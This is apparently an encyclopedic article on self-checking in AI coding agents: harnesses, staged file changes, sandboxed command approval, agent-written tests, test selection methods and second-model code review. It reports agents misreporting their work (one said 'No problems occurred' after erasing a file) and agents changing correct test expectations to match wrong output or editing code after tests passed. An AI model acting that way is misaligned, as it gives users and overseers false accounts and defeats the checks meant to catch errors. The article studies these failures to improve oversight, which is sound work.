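# Self-checking in AI coding agents: testing code, reviewing it and inspecting file changes before they take effect

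## What a coding agent's self-check consists of

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a program, the action runs, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are widely used examples. A single request can set off hundreds of actions, and few users read them all, so developers have built checks into the software around the model. That software can make the agent test its own code, send the code to a second model for review, and hold back file changes until a person or an automated process accepts them. These checks make up the agent's self-check, although much of it happens outside the model that wrote the code.

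### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent acts on that text. A program sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for a specific action, such as listing the files in a folder. The program runs any tool the model calls, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model sends a message instead of another tool call. If the model writes in that message that it fixed a bug, the loop itself does not test whether it did.

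UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 course slides, separates three layers. The model chooses a step, a program called the harness checks the step against its permissions and routes it to a tool, and the operating system runs the resulting process. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs the tool, so the harness is the natural place for a check.

How much information a harness has about an action before it happens depends on the tool. A file-editing tool receives the file's name and the new text, so the harness can show the change as a diff (a list of the lines removed and added) before the file changes. The shell tool receives a command, like one a developer would type into a terminal, and passes it to the operating system. The command may start a thousand-line script whose contents don't appear in the tool call.

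This difference shows up in real harnesses. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a harness built for its experiments. The file tools block the model from overwriting a file it has not yet read, and they scan Python code for errors after each edit. A model that edits files through the shell bypasses both checks. Before its editing tools change a file, Claude Code saves a snapshot that can be restored later. Anthropic warns in the product's glossary that restoring a snapshot does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless Claude had already edited that file with those tools.

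### One small task in four stages

Suppose a project's build writes compiled code to a folder called `build` and web pages to one called `out`. The command `make clean` should delete everything the build produced so that the next build starts fresh, but its instructions, in a file called the Makefile, cover only `build`. Old pages are piling up in `out`, so the user asks the agent to fix the command.

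The first stage is to generate a change. The agent reads the Makefile and edits one line, which gives this diff:

```diff
 clean:
-	rm -rf build
+	rm -rf build out
```

(`rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.)

The next step is the cross-check, in which the agent runs `make clean`, rebuilds the project and runs its tests. The harness may also give the request and the diff to a second model, which reads them without access to the first model's reasoning.

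Suppose all fourteen tests pass and the second model finds no fault. The third stage is to evaluate that evidence, which is weaker than it looks because the tests exercise the program and none of them covers `make clean`. They show only that the rebuild worked. Listing the project folder right after the clean would show whether the old pages were gone. In its training material, Anthropic tells users to have the agent paste the literal output of the tests and the build, so that the evidence comes from the tools and not from the model's account of them.

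In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where they could tell how it reacted. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

The last stage is to inspect the file changes before they take effect. The harness compares the project folder with its state before the agent began. The Makefile has changed and the old pages are gone, both as requested, but `out/notes.md` is gone too. The user wrote that file by hand, so a build can't recreate it. The approver (the person, rule or model that decides whether to allow an action or keep its effects) rejects the change and gives the missing file as the reason. The agent then rewrites the line so that it deletes only the web pages.

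The cross-check in stage two had already run `make clean`, which in the user's real folder would have destroyed the notes two stages before anyone looked for them. Because running a test can itself change files, the harness needs staging, a separate layer that holds the agent's file changes and leaves the real files as they were. This layer must be in place before the first check runs.

### Correct code and safe actions

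The one-line edit did what the user asked, but running it would have destroyed the user's work. Whether code is correct and whether an action is safe for the user's files are separate questions. A change can also be safe but incorrect. For example, an agent that misspells `out` in the Makefile does no harm but leaves the problem unfixed.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the first combination "harmful success" and defines it in a way that a computer can check. Each task comes with a task test and a harm test, and a run is a harmful success if the task test passes and the harm test triggers. The best agent measured, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed fewer than 45% of the tasks without triggering the harm test. To build the benchmark, one agent kept making small changes to a task until another agent completed it harmfully, so the result is not a rate for everyday work.

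*SABER* (2026) also uses tasks with a trap, where the development request is legitimate but the obvious solution does damage. Of 9,308 runs across its models, 41.6% ended in what the benchmark classes as harmful completion, and only 2.2% in a justified refusal. In the scenario with no attacker, where harm comes from the agent's own mistakes, 68.3% of runs did harm. The rate of harm depends heavily on the model. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents with no approval step on the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell. After false alarms in the scoring were corrected, one agent had done harm in 19.7% of the tasks and the other in 52.7%.

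OpenAI scores the two properties separately for its own models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) warns that simple instructions like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. It reports that the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran the same kind of evaluation on the later GPT-5.5. A model can improve at programming without improving on this measure, and a project's own test suite may not reveal a destructive action, because the suite tests the program and the lost file may be unrelated to it.

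### The manual work that the checks replace

A careful user without any of this machinery has four jobs, and each of them mainly serves one of the two questions.

| Job done by hand | Automatic substitute | Mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the diff | A second model reviews it | Is the code correct? |
| Running the tests | The agent runs them and returns the output | Is the code correct? |
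| Approving each command | A rule or a model acts as approver | Is the action safe? |
| Looking through the folder afterwards | The harness lists the changed files and holds the changes back | Is the action safe? |

According to the UT Austin slides, students should decide before the edits whether the change is the right one to make, and decide before accepting it whether it did what was intended. They should also name in advance the evidence that will settle the second decision, since people otherwise accept a result because they liked the plan.

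Claude Code already replaces some human review with automated review. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, its Manual mode asks the user before each file edit and shell command. In recent versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in Auto mode instead, and a classifier model reviews most actions in the user's place. One motive for such designs is approval fatigue, in which users see so many permission prompts that they start accepting them unread.

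For correctness, Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) starts from the signals Claude already picks up unprompted, such as failing tests and runtime errors. Any check the user still does by hand after each change is a candidate for a written procedure that the agent runs itself. One example is a rule that rejects any database change that drops a column without a step to carry its data over. A general-purpose tool would not check for this, but a user who has repeatedly caught the problem by hand can write the rule in a sentence.

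### Two meanings of "before execution"

A product that promises to check commands before execution may mean either of two quite different things.

The check may judge the command without running it. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that takes each shell command in isolation and returns allow, warn or deny. The command can't do any harm during the check, but the verdict depends on a rule's or model's prediction of what the command will do, and the command's text can be a poor guide to that. Wu and colleagues give the example of running `make clean && make` in two projects. The Makefile in one project deletes only the `build` folder, while the Makefile in the other deletes the source code and the project's saved history. An approver that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases.

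An approver could also open the Makefile. In the invented project, it would find `rm -rf build out` but would still have to guess what `out` contained. Even simple commands can change files in ways that are easy to miss. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) includes a controlled test of a detector that searches command text for signs of a file change. The detector missed an ordinary copy command and a short Python script, both of which altered a source file. Another command changed the file but ended with an error code, so a reported failure doesn't prove that the files are intact.

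The other kind of check runs the command in a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the command can reach), and a decision is made before any changes reach the real files. In the system that Wu and colleagues built, the harness takes a snapshot of the environment, runs the command there with the network switched off, and withholds the output from the agent. An approver then reads a short report of the observed effects: files changed or deleted, connections attempted, and passwords or keys read. If the approver allows the command, the harness keeps the new state (a commit). If not, it restores the snapshot (a rollback) and tells the agent why. For the invented project, the report would include the deletion of `out/notes.md`, so the approver would not have to guess whether the command deletes that file.

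"Before execution" is a slightly odd name for this, since the command has already run by the time anyone decides whether to keep its changes. But it has not yet affected the files the user cares about. The protection is also limited to what happens inside the sandbox. A rollback cannot recall a message that has already left the machine, which is why Wu and colleagues switch the network off.

### Verifiers that compute and verifiers that judge

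A verifier is anything that evaluates the agent's work. Some verifiers compute an answer. A compiler translates the code and stops if it is malformed, a type checker confirms that each function receives the right kind of value, and a test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. Each of these should give the same answer every time it runs on the same code. A model can also act as a verifier by reading the code and assessing it, but its assessment may change from one reading to the next.

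*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) calls the two types computational and inferential. Computational checks finish in milliseconds to seconds, so they can run on every change, and they reliably find structural faults such as duplicated code or missing test coverage. Inferential checks, in which a model reviews the work, are slower and cost more, but they can at least try to judge things a compiler doesn't, such as whether a solution is far more elaborate than the problem needs. According to the article, neither type reliably catches a wrong diagnosis of the problem, features nobody asked for, or instructions the agent misunderstood. No verifier can make up for a user's failure to say clearly what they wanted.

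Some evidence suggests that running a check works better than rereading. The UT Austin slides report an experiment in which the software company LangChain changed an agent's harness but not its model, and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks carried out in a terminal) from 52.8 to 66.5. Under the old harness, the agent would write a solution, reread it, find it satisfactory and stop. The new harness required it to run a check before finishing, and the slides describe this rule as the largest single contributor to the gain. LangChain also changed several other things, including the planning instructions, so the 13.7-point gain can't be attributed to the rule alone.

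Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a second language model is external to the first but not independent of it, because the two tend to err in related ways, whereas the result of running the code does not depend on any model's judgment. This seems a good reason to prefer executed checks where they exist. It is a weaker argument against model review itself, since two models may share only some of their blind spots.

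Either type of verifier can make two kinds of error. A false pass accepts wrong code or a harmful action, and a false block stops correct code or a harmless action. Even a computed check can err, because a test only compares the output with an expected value that someone chose. If the same agent wrote both the code and the test, both can contain the same misreading of the request.

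## Checking the code with tests the agent writes itself

A request for new behavior often arrives without a test for it, so the agent has to write one. Suppose the user of the invented project wants a function that lists the web pages nobody has changed for at least 30 days. The agent writes the function and then two tests, and the harness runs them. One test fails: it expected `["a.html"]` and the function returned `["b.html"]`, because the agent wrote the comparison backwards. The agent reads the message, turns the comparison round and runs the tests again. Both pass, and it stops with this code:

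```python
def stale_pages(ages, limit):
    return [page for page, days in ages.items() if days > limit]

def test_old_page():
    assert stale_pages({"a.html": 45, "b.html": 3}, 30) == ["a.html"]

def test_boundary():
    assert stale_pages({"c.html": 30}, 30) == []
```

The function is still wrong. The user asked for pages at least 30 days old, so `c.html` belongs in the list and `>` should be `>=`. The agent tested the boundary, but it misread the request the same way in the test as in the code, so the test passed falsely. If the agent had written the function correctly, `test_boundary` would have failed, and the loop would have led the agent towards breaking correct code.

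When a test fails, the code, the test or both may be wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026) therefore describes a loop in which the model writes the tests before the code and may revise either after a failure. After a success, the harness suggests adding stronger tests, and the model can finish once it is confident in the code. The risk is that the model will change a correct test so that wrong code passes.

Loops like this are a few years old. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) cites Self-Debugging, a 2024 method in which a model revises its program using the results of running it and its own explanation of the code. It also cites Olausson and colleagues (2024), who found that the gains from self-repair are often modest once the computation used for repairs is counted, and that repairs succeed more often when the feedback comes from a stronger model or a human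 programmer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models that reconsidered their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback did not improve, and sometimes got worse. These studies used models that are now several generations old, but their results explain why later designs rely so heavily on running the code.

### Choosing a program by agreement

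An agent can also write many versions of a program and pick one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, sample a large number of programs and a large number of tests from the same model, then run every program on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and each group gets a score:

score = (programs in the group) × (tests they all pass)

The method returns any program from the group with the highest score. If four programs pass the same seven tests, their group scores 28. A group of five other programs that pass the same three tests scores 15, so the method chooses from the smaller group.

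A group with more programs can also win despite passing fewer tests. In one real case, 30 programs mishandled a boundary, much as `stale_pages` does, and passed 226 of the generated tests. A group of 61 correct programs passed only 218, but its score, the number of programs times the number of tests, was much higher (13,298 against 6,780).

The rule assumes that the model writes its programs and tests independently of each other, and that wrong programs are wrong in different ways and so rarely agree by chance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the rule raised the share that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%.

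If the model tends to misread the request in a particular way, six of its programs might compute the same wrong result and eight of its tests might expect it. This group would score 48 and beat the four correct programs, which score 28. Chen and colleagues show a real example, in which a problem asked for the "sum( first index value, last index value)" of a list. Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three programs correctly added only the first and last values and passed 158 tests, for a score of 474. The correct group passed more tests but needed one more program to win.

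Such cases were common with a weaker model, code-cushman-001. For 53 of the 164 problems, it wrote a correct program but the rule ranked another group first. The researchers attributed about a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases and missing import lines. In the rest, the model failed to understand the problem.

CodeT remains a standard point of comparison, but it takes a lot of computation. With 100 programs and up to 500 tests per problem, it can need 50,000 runs for a single HumanEval function. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) keeps the limit of 500 tests for short problems but cuts it to 100 for the longer ones in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, because generating tests for those takes so much more computation. In a large project where one test run takes minutes, an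 agent is more likely to write one program and a handful of tests.

### Why a model's tests share its errors

In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that wrong programs differ from each other, using 200 problems from the contest site AtCoder. They recorded each wrong program as a row of numbers, with +1 for every official test it passed and −1 for every test it failed, and computed the cosine similarity between rows. Two programs with identical results score 1, and two programs that each fail a different one of four tests score 0. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, and pairs from the same model scored even higher. Wrong programs by human contestants varied much more.

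The same study ran models' solutions on tests the models had written themselves. When a model chose the inputs and a correct program supplied the expected outputs, the model's solutions passed up to 5% more often than on the official tests. When the model also wrote the expected outputs, the difference was as much as 40%. Most of the inflation therefore seems to come from the expected outputs, where a model can repeat its misreading of the problem. The models still failed some of their own tests, so the tests were worth running. Combining tests from several models exposed a wider range of errors.

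Writing more tests helps less than one might hope. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, give an approximate formula for the diminishing return. Let *p* be the average chance that one test exposes the fault in a given program, and let ρ be the average correlation between tests, meaning how far they tend to catch or miss the same faults. Then *n* tests are worth only about

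n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and the chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is at most about 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. Take *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 as an illustration. Ten tests then catch the fault at most 43% of the time and a hundred tests 62%. No number of tests gets past 65%, because n_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10. If the tests were independent, a hundred of them would catch the fault almost every time.

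Ma and colleagues also had models write 50 tests per problem, with both inputs and outputs, and ran them on wrong programs that human contestants had submitted. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of these programs, and they caught every known wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems. Human mistakes are harder to catch than a model's own, but an agent working in an existing project has to deal with human code as well.

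### Filtering out invalid tests

Many of the tests that models write are wrong. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, call a test valid if a known correct program passes it. When three models wrote each test in a single step, between 35% and 70% of the tests were valid, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers examined 100 invalid tests by hand. In 28, the model had invented a requirement that was not in the description, and in 19 it had called a library function incorrectly. Another 12 resulted from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions.

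Their remedy is to choose a test's input and its expected output separately. The model first writes a skeleton of the test, with an input and a function call but no expected value. It then completes the skeleton several times, and the method keeps the most frequent completion. The model also writes several candidate programs, questioning and revising each one. The method picks the best program using a variant of CodeT's rule, then discards every test that this program fails.

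For Gemma 3.3, the weakest of the three models, the majority vote raised the share of valid tests on a hard set of library-programming tasks from 35% to 51%, and the filter raised it to 90%. The filter also discarded about a tenth of the valid tests. That loss seems acceptable, because the remaining suite still caught 72% of planted bugs, compared with 74% before.

The filter cannot remove a misreading that most of the programs share, since it treats the winning program as correct. The variant of the scoring rule multiplies the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs, so that a group's size counts for less. This adjustment is sensible, but the wrong group still wins in the earlier examples. The six wrong programs with eight wrong tests score 19.6, against 14 for the four correct ones, and in the real case of the misread sum, the wrong group wins by 276 to 274.

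### Do agents that write more tests solve more tasks?

The experiments so far use short, self-contained problems. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as solved if the agent's code passes tests that the agent never sees. The harness gave each model a shell and a brief suggestion to test edge cases, and the model decided everything else.

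| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and came within three points of the leader. But the models in the table differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tests on any one model. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks within a model is also inconclusive. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote tests in 97.5% of the tasks it solved and 97.8% of those it didn't. Agents ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.45 times, against 4.82 on tasks they solved), probably because harder tasks take more attempts.

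For a more direct comparison, the researchers changed the prompts to tell GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. The models' behavior changed a great deal (GPT-5.2 now wrote tests on 93.2% of the tasks), but the number of tasks they solved changed little. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under both prompts; with the new one, it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Gemini solved 5 fewer when told to write tests. DeepSeek solved 9 fewer and Kimi 13 fewer when told not to. None of these differences was statistically significant.

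The study counted only new test files, so it doesn't show that testing is useless to a coding agent. An agent that wrote none could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code in the shell. The margins of error are also wide enough to include a real effect. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each condition had only one run per task, and there were some differences in software version between the old runs and the new ones.

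The contents of the test files may explain part of the result. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyze used more print statements than assertions, which compare a value with an expected one. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and 5 assertions. Printing a value helps an agent understand the program, but a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong, so the agent has to notice the error itself.

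The clearest finding for someone configuring an agent is the cost of writing tests. Without new test files, Kimi used 49.0% fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model reads and is billed for). An instruction to "always write tests" therefore adds cost, and on this evidence the benefit is uncertain. It would probably be better for the instruction to name the behavior that the test must check.

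### When the agent's tests pass and the code is wrong

In the finite element study published in November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues examined what agents had checked before they handed in wrong code. Finite element analysis divides a structure into small pieces to compute how it bends, stretches or vibrates. Self-checking is difficult here because the code can run without errors and produce plausible numbers while computing the wrong thing.

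The researchers gave 15 models 17 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. A program succeeded if its output matched that of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs. The models also wrote tests in a separate exercise, where a test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Writing correct programs and writing good tests proved to be quite different skills. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate on programs, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 54.1% on programs and 74.3% on tests.

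Six of the models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code, in two harnesses. One was OpenHands, a widely used open-source harness. The other was SimpleAgent, built by the researchers, which offers only two actions, running Python and submitting. To measure consistency, the researchers used five attempts at each task to estimate the chance that three attempts would all succeed. If three of the five succeed, only one of the ten ways to pick three attempts contains no failure, so the task scores 10%. By this measure, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9% without running its code, 77.1% in SimpleAgent and 78.8% in OpenHands. Three of the other five models also improved in SimpleAgent, but two fell slightly, GPT-5.6 Luna from 38.8% to 38.2% and GLM-5.2 from 42.9% to 41.2%.

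In 249 runs, an agent finished and submitted a program that failed the evaluation. Three language models independently labeled the weaknesses in the agent's checks in each run, using definitions the researchers had developed by reading more than 20 of the runs. A fourth model settled the 145 cases where the labels differed. A run could have several weaknesses.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
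|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D solver only on a perfect cube; it failed on a distorted shape |
| Only generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix and other general properties as proof that the formulas were right |
| Code and test share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both the program and the expected results |
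| Test or its interpretation changed to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the untested version |
| Assertions too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected result, so an answer of zero would pass |

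All 249 agents had checked their work in some way. Shared errors, the problem that CodeT runs into, still occur in the models of 2026 and appear in more than a quarter of the runs. But in most of the runs, the tests either never reached the conditions in which the program was wrong or checked something that a wrong program could also satisfy. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests on the cube were correct but too limited. It needed a test with a different shape, so an independent review of the expected values would not have helped.

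The percentages cover only failed runs. The researchers did not label the successful ones, so we can't tell from these figures how often an agent succeeds despite thin coverage. Language models assigned the labels, and some may be wrong.

Of the 15 cases of late edits, 14 occurred in SimpleAgent, which accepts a submission if the most recent run ended without an error but doesn't check that the agent is submitting the code it ran. A harness can fix this by rerunning the saved tests on the exact files the agent submits.

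These findings led the researchers to try separate agents for coding and testing. Both agents read the task description, but each has its own conversation history. The tester can run the coder's program but can't read its source, so it has to derive its tests from the description. It keeps its tests and reruns them all on each new version of the program. The coder gets written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can submit the program.

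On one task, Claude Fable 5.1, the coder, wrote a program that matched a known exact solution to within about 0.00000000001. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes (divisions of the structure into pieces), and the program failed 7 of the tester's 15 tests. After one correction, it still failed 4. The tester then shifted the object's entire boundary by the same amount, which should move every interior point by that amount too, and found one in the wrong place. The coder traced this to an incorrect derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests accumulated by then, as well as the independent evaluation.

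With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts was 88.8%, the highest in the study. Claude Opus 5 working alone in SimpleAgent scored 77.1%, but this difference doesn't isolate the effect of adding a tester, because the models also differ. The study didn't run Astra or Fable alone as agents, but without running any code they scored 68.8% and 79.4% respectively. The pair beat both scores, though some of the gain may come from being able to run and revise programs. The pair's 85 runs cost $65.72, compared with $38.54 for Claude Opus 5 alone.

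Swapping the roles gave 84.7%. This is a little surprising, since Astra had been far better than Fable at writing tests in the separate exercise. But the difference is only ten failed submissions instead of six, so it may well be chance. Hamdi and colleagues call the setup exploratory and recommend comparing it with single agents on an equal budget. Until someone does, the case for a separate tester rests mostly on how it works. The tester does not inherit the coder's assumptions, and it keeps the tests that the coder has already failed.

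### Training a model to write better tests

Another approach is to reward a model for writing good tests during training. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model alternates between writing code and writing tests. It receives a reward when its code passes more of the official tests than the previous version of the code did. The reward for its tests is based on the share of them that a known correct solution passes.

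A model rewarded for its tests could write trivial code that is easy to test, so the researchers give no credit for test quality to the turns in which it writes code. They also give each round of testing credit for the improvement in the code that follows it, because otherwise a model could earn rewards for valid tests that never find anything wrong.

The trained model solved 36.9% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems on its first turn and 42.4% after 19 turns, although its training had allowed at most three. Revision corrected 10.56% of the wrong solutions and made only 0.18% of the correct ones wrong. But rewarding each turn separately seems to have contributed little. In a comparison on another base model, it produced a result of 38.0%, compared with 37.5% when only the final program was rewarded.

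During training, the known solution is also used to filter out invalid tests before they can mislead the model. In real use there is no known solution, and the loop treats every test the model writes as valid. Training can make a wrong test less likely, but the agent that wrote `test_boundary` would still have no known solution to check it against.

### Tests written by people

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) compared how well their system fixes issues when people write the tests and when it writes them itself. The system divides the work among several agents. One reads the project and proposes a fix, the harness runs the tests, and a separate agent investigates each failure with a debugger and reports back. On SWE-bench Verified, the system solved 94.3% of the issues with human-written tests and either 68.0% or 69.8% with its own (the paper gives both figures).

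The system reached 94.3% when it was given the human-written tests that the benchmark uses for grading and normally hides. The result shows that it could nearly always write code that met a precise, executable statement of the goal, but the code may still have been wrong in ways the tests did not cover.

Han and colleagues also looked at the issues for which all of the system's own tests were good, meaning that they failed on the original code and passed once the project's real fix was in place. The system solved 93.3% of those issues, almost the same rate as with human tests. The researchers conclude that writing valid tests is the main remaining obstacle. That is plausible, but issues for which a model can write good tests may also be easier to fix, so better tests alone might not raise the success rate on the other issues to the same level.

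An agent can check the first half of that definition before it starts on a fix, by running its new test on the old code and confirming that it fails. The second half depends on knowing the right answer, and there a user can contribute a lot with very little typing. For the function that lists old pages, one line is enough to expose the error:

```python
assert stale_pages({"c.html": 30}, 30) == ["c.html"]
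```

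## Having a second model review the change

A user who never writes that assertion can still have a second model compare the function with the request. By reading alone, the reviewer may notice that `days > limit` leaves out a page exactly 30 days old, even though the agent's tests pass. But it can also repeat the coder's misreading, or reject a correct function for a fault that isn't there. How often each happens depends on which model reviews the code, what it can see and how the harness puts the question. (Models that approve commands judge safety, not correctness.)

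### Choosing the reviewer

The simplest option is to ask the model that wrote the code to review it in the same conversation. Its context includes the request and the relevant files, but also its earlier reasoning, including any misreading of the request, such as taking "at least" to mean "more than". To exclude that reasoning, the harness can start a second run of the same model in a fresh context, often called a subagent, and give it the request and the change. The subagent interprets the request again, but it may well misread it in the same way because it has the same training. The other options are a model trained specifically for review and a model from another developer.

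Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared some of these options in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), using 37 open-weight models and nine sets of problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and general knowledge. None of the problems involved programming. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, without the conversation that produced the answer, then reasoned about them and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". When a model checked its own answers, the setup therefore resembled a fresh-context review.

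The researchers measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

If a model answers 60% of the problems correctly, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. That is roughly the improvement to expect if the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in another model family. Strong models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a closely related model had produced it.

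One possible reason is that strong reasoning models already check their work as they go, so another check by the same model adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. These results favor a reviewer from a different family, but they don't show how much a fresh context helps by itself, because none of the verifiers kept the original conversation. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for today's coding agents.

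### What the reviewer can see and run

If the agent changes `stale_pages` to return each page's age along with its name, the diff may look fine but break a script elsewhere in the project that expects a plain list of names. A reviewer given only the diff can't detect this, but one with access to the whole repository (the project's files and their history) can search for every use of the function. If it can also run code, it can confirm that the script fails. This run needs staging, as the coder's own tests do.

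OpenAI found that a model reviews changes much better when it can read the whole repository and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that the company trained as part of GPT-5-Codex. Most earlier attempts gave the model a diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines, which is fast but leaves out how the change interacts with the rest of the project. With the wider access, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A likely explanation is that a reviewer with these tools can test a suspicion and drop it if it is wrong, before anyone has to read it. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

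People judged the models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given only the diff and a default prompt, found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Comments from GPT-5-Codex were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer wrong comments, because users bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. The team wanted comments that maximize this quantity:

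P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a wrong one wastes another 10. A comment that is 80% likely to be correct then saves 17 minutes on average, and one that is 20% likely to be correct loses 7. The break-even point is 37.5%. Projects can adjust how readily the reviewer comments by instructing it to report anything from only the most critical problems to as many findings as possible. A reviewer with strict instructions doesn't report problems it is unsure of, so a review with no comments is weak evidence that the code is right. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

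The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people and 52.7% of comments overall. These numbers are only a loose guide to how often the comments were right. Authors can ignore valid comments, and Codex, which often helped make the changes, may have made some unnecessary edits because it accepted comments without checking them.

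In another experiment, the team varied how much computation the reviewer could use and counted how many known bugs it found. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computation the coder had used. But it consistently found fewer bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and reducing its computation lowered the number it found more for Codex's code. Part of the reason may be that the coder and the reviewer are the same underlying model and miss the same bugs, although the two kinds of code may also differ in how hard they are to check. An earlier review model had found the known bugs and a person had confirmed them, so they would not include any bug that both the earlier and current reviewers overlook.

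### When reviewers reject correct code

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models more than 700 short tasks, each with a correct solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 22.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 11.0% when it had to explain and fix any fault. The drop was smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash (from 59.1% to 53.0%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 78.0% to 67.0%).

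A reviewer that accepted everything would get a perfect score on this test. For the follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen therefore paired each correct program with a buggy version. Five models read the programs without running them. The results for HumanEval were:

| Model | Correct code rejected, yes or no only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, yes or no only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
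|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

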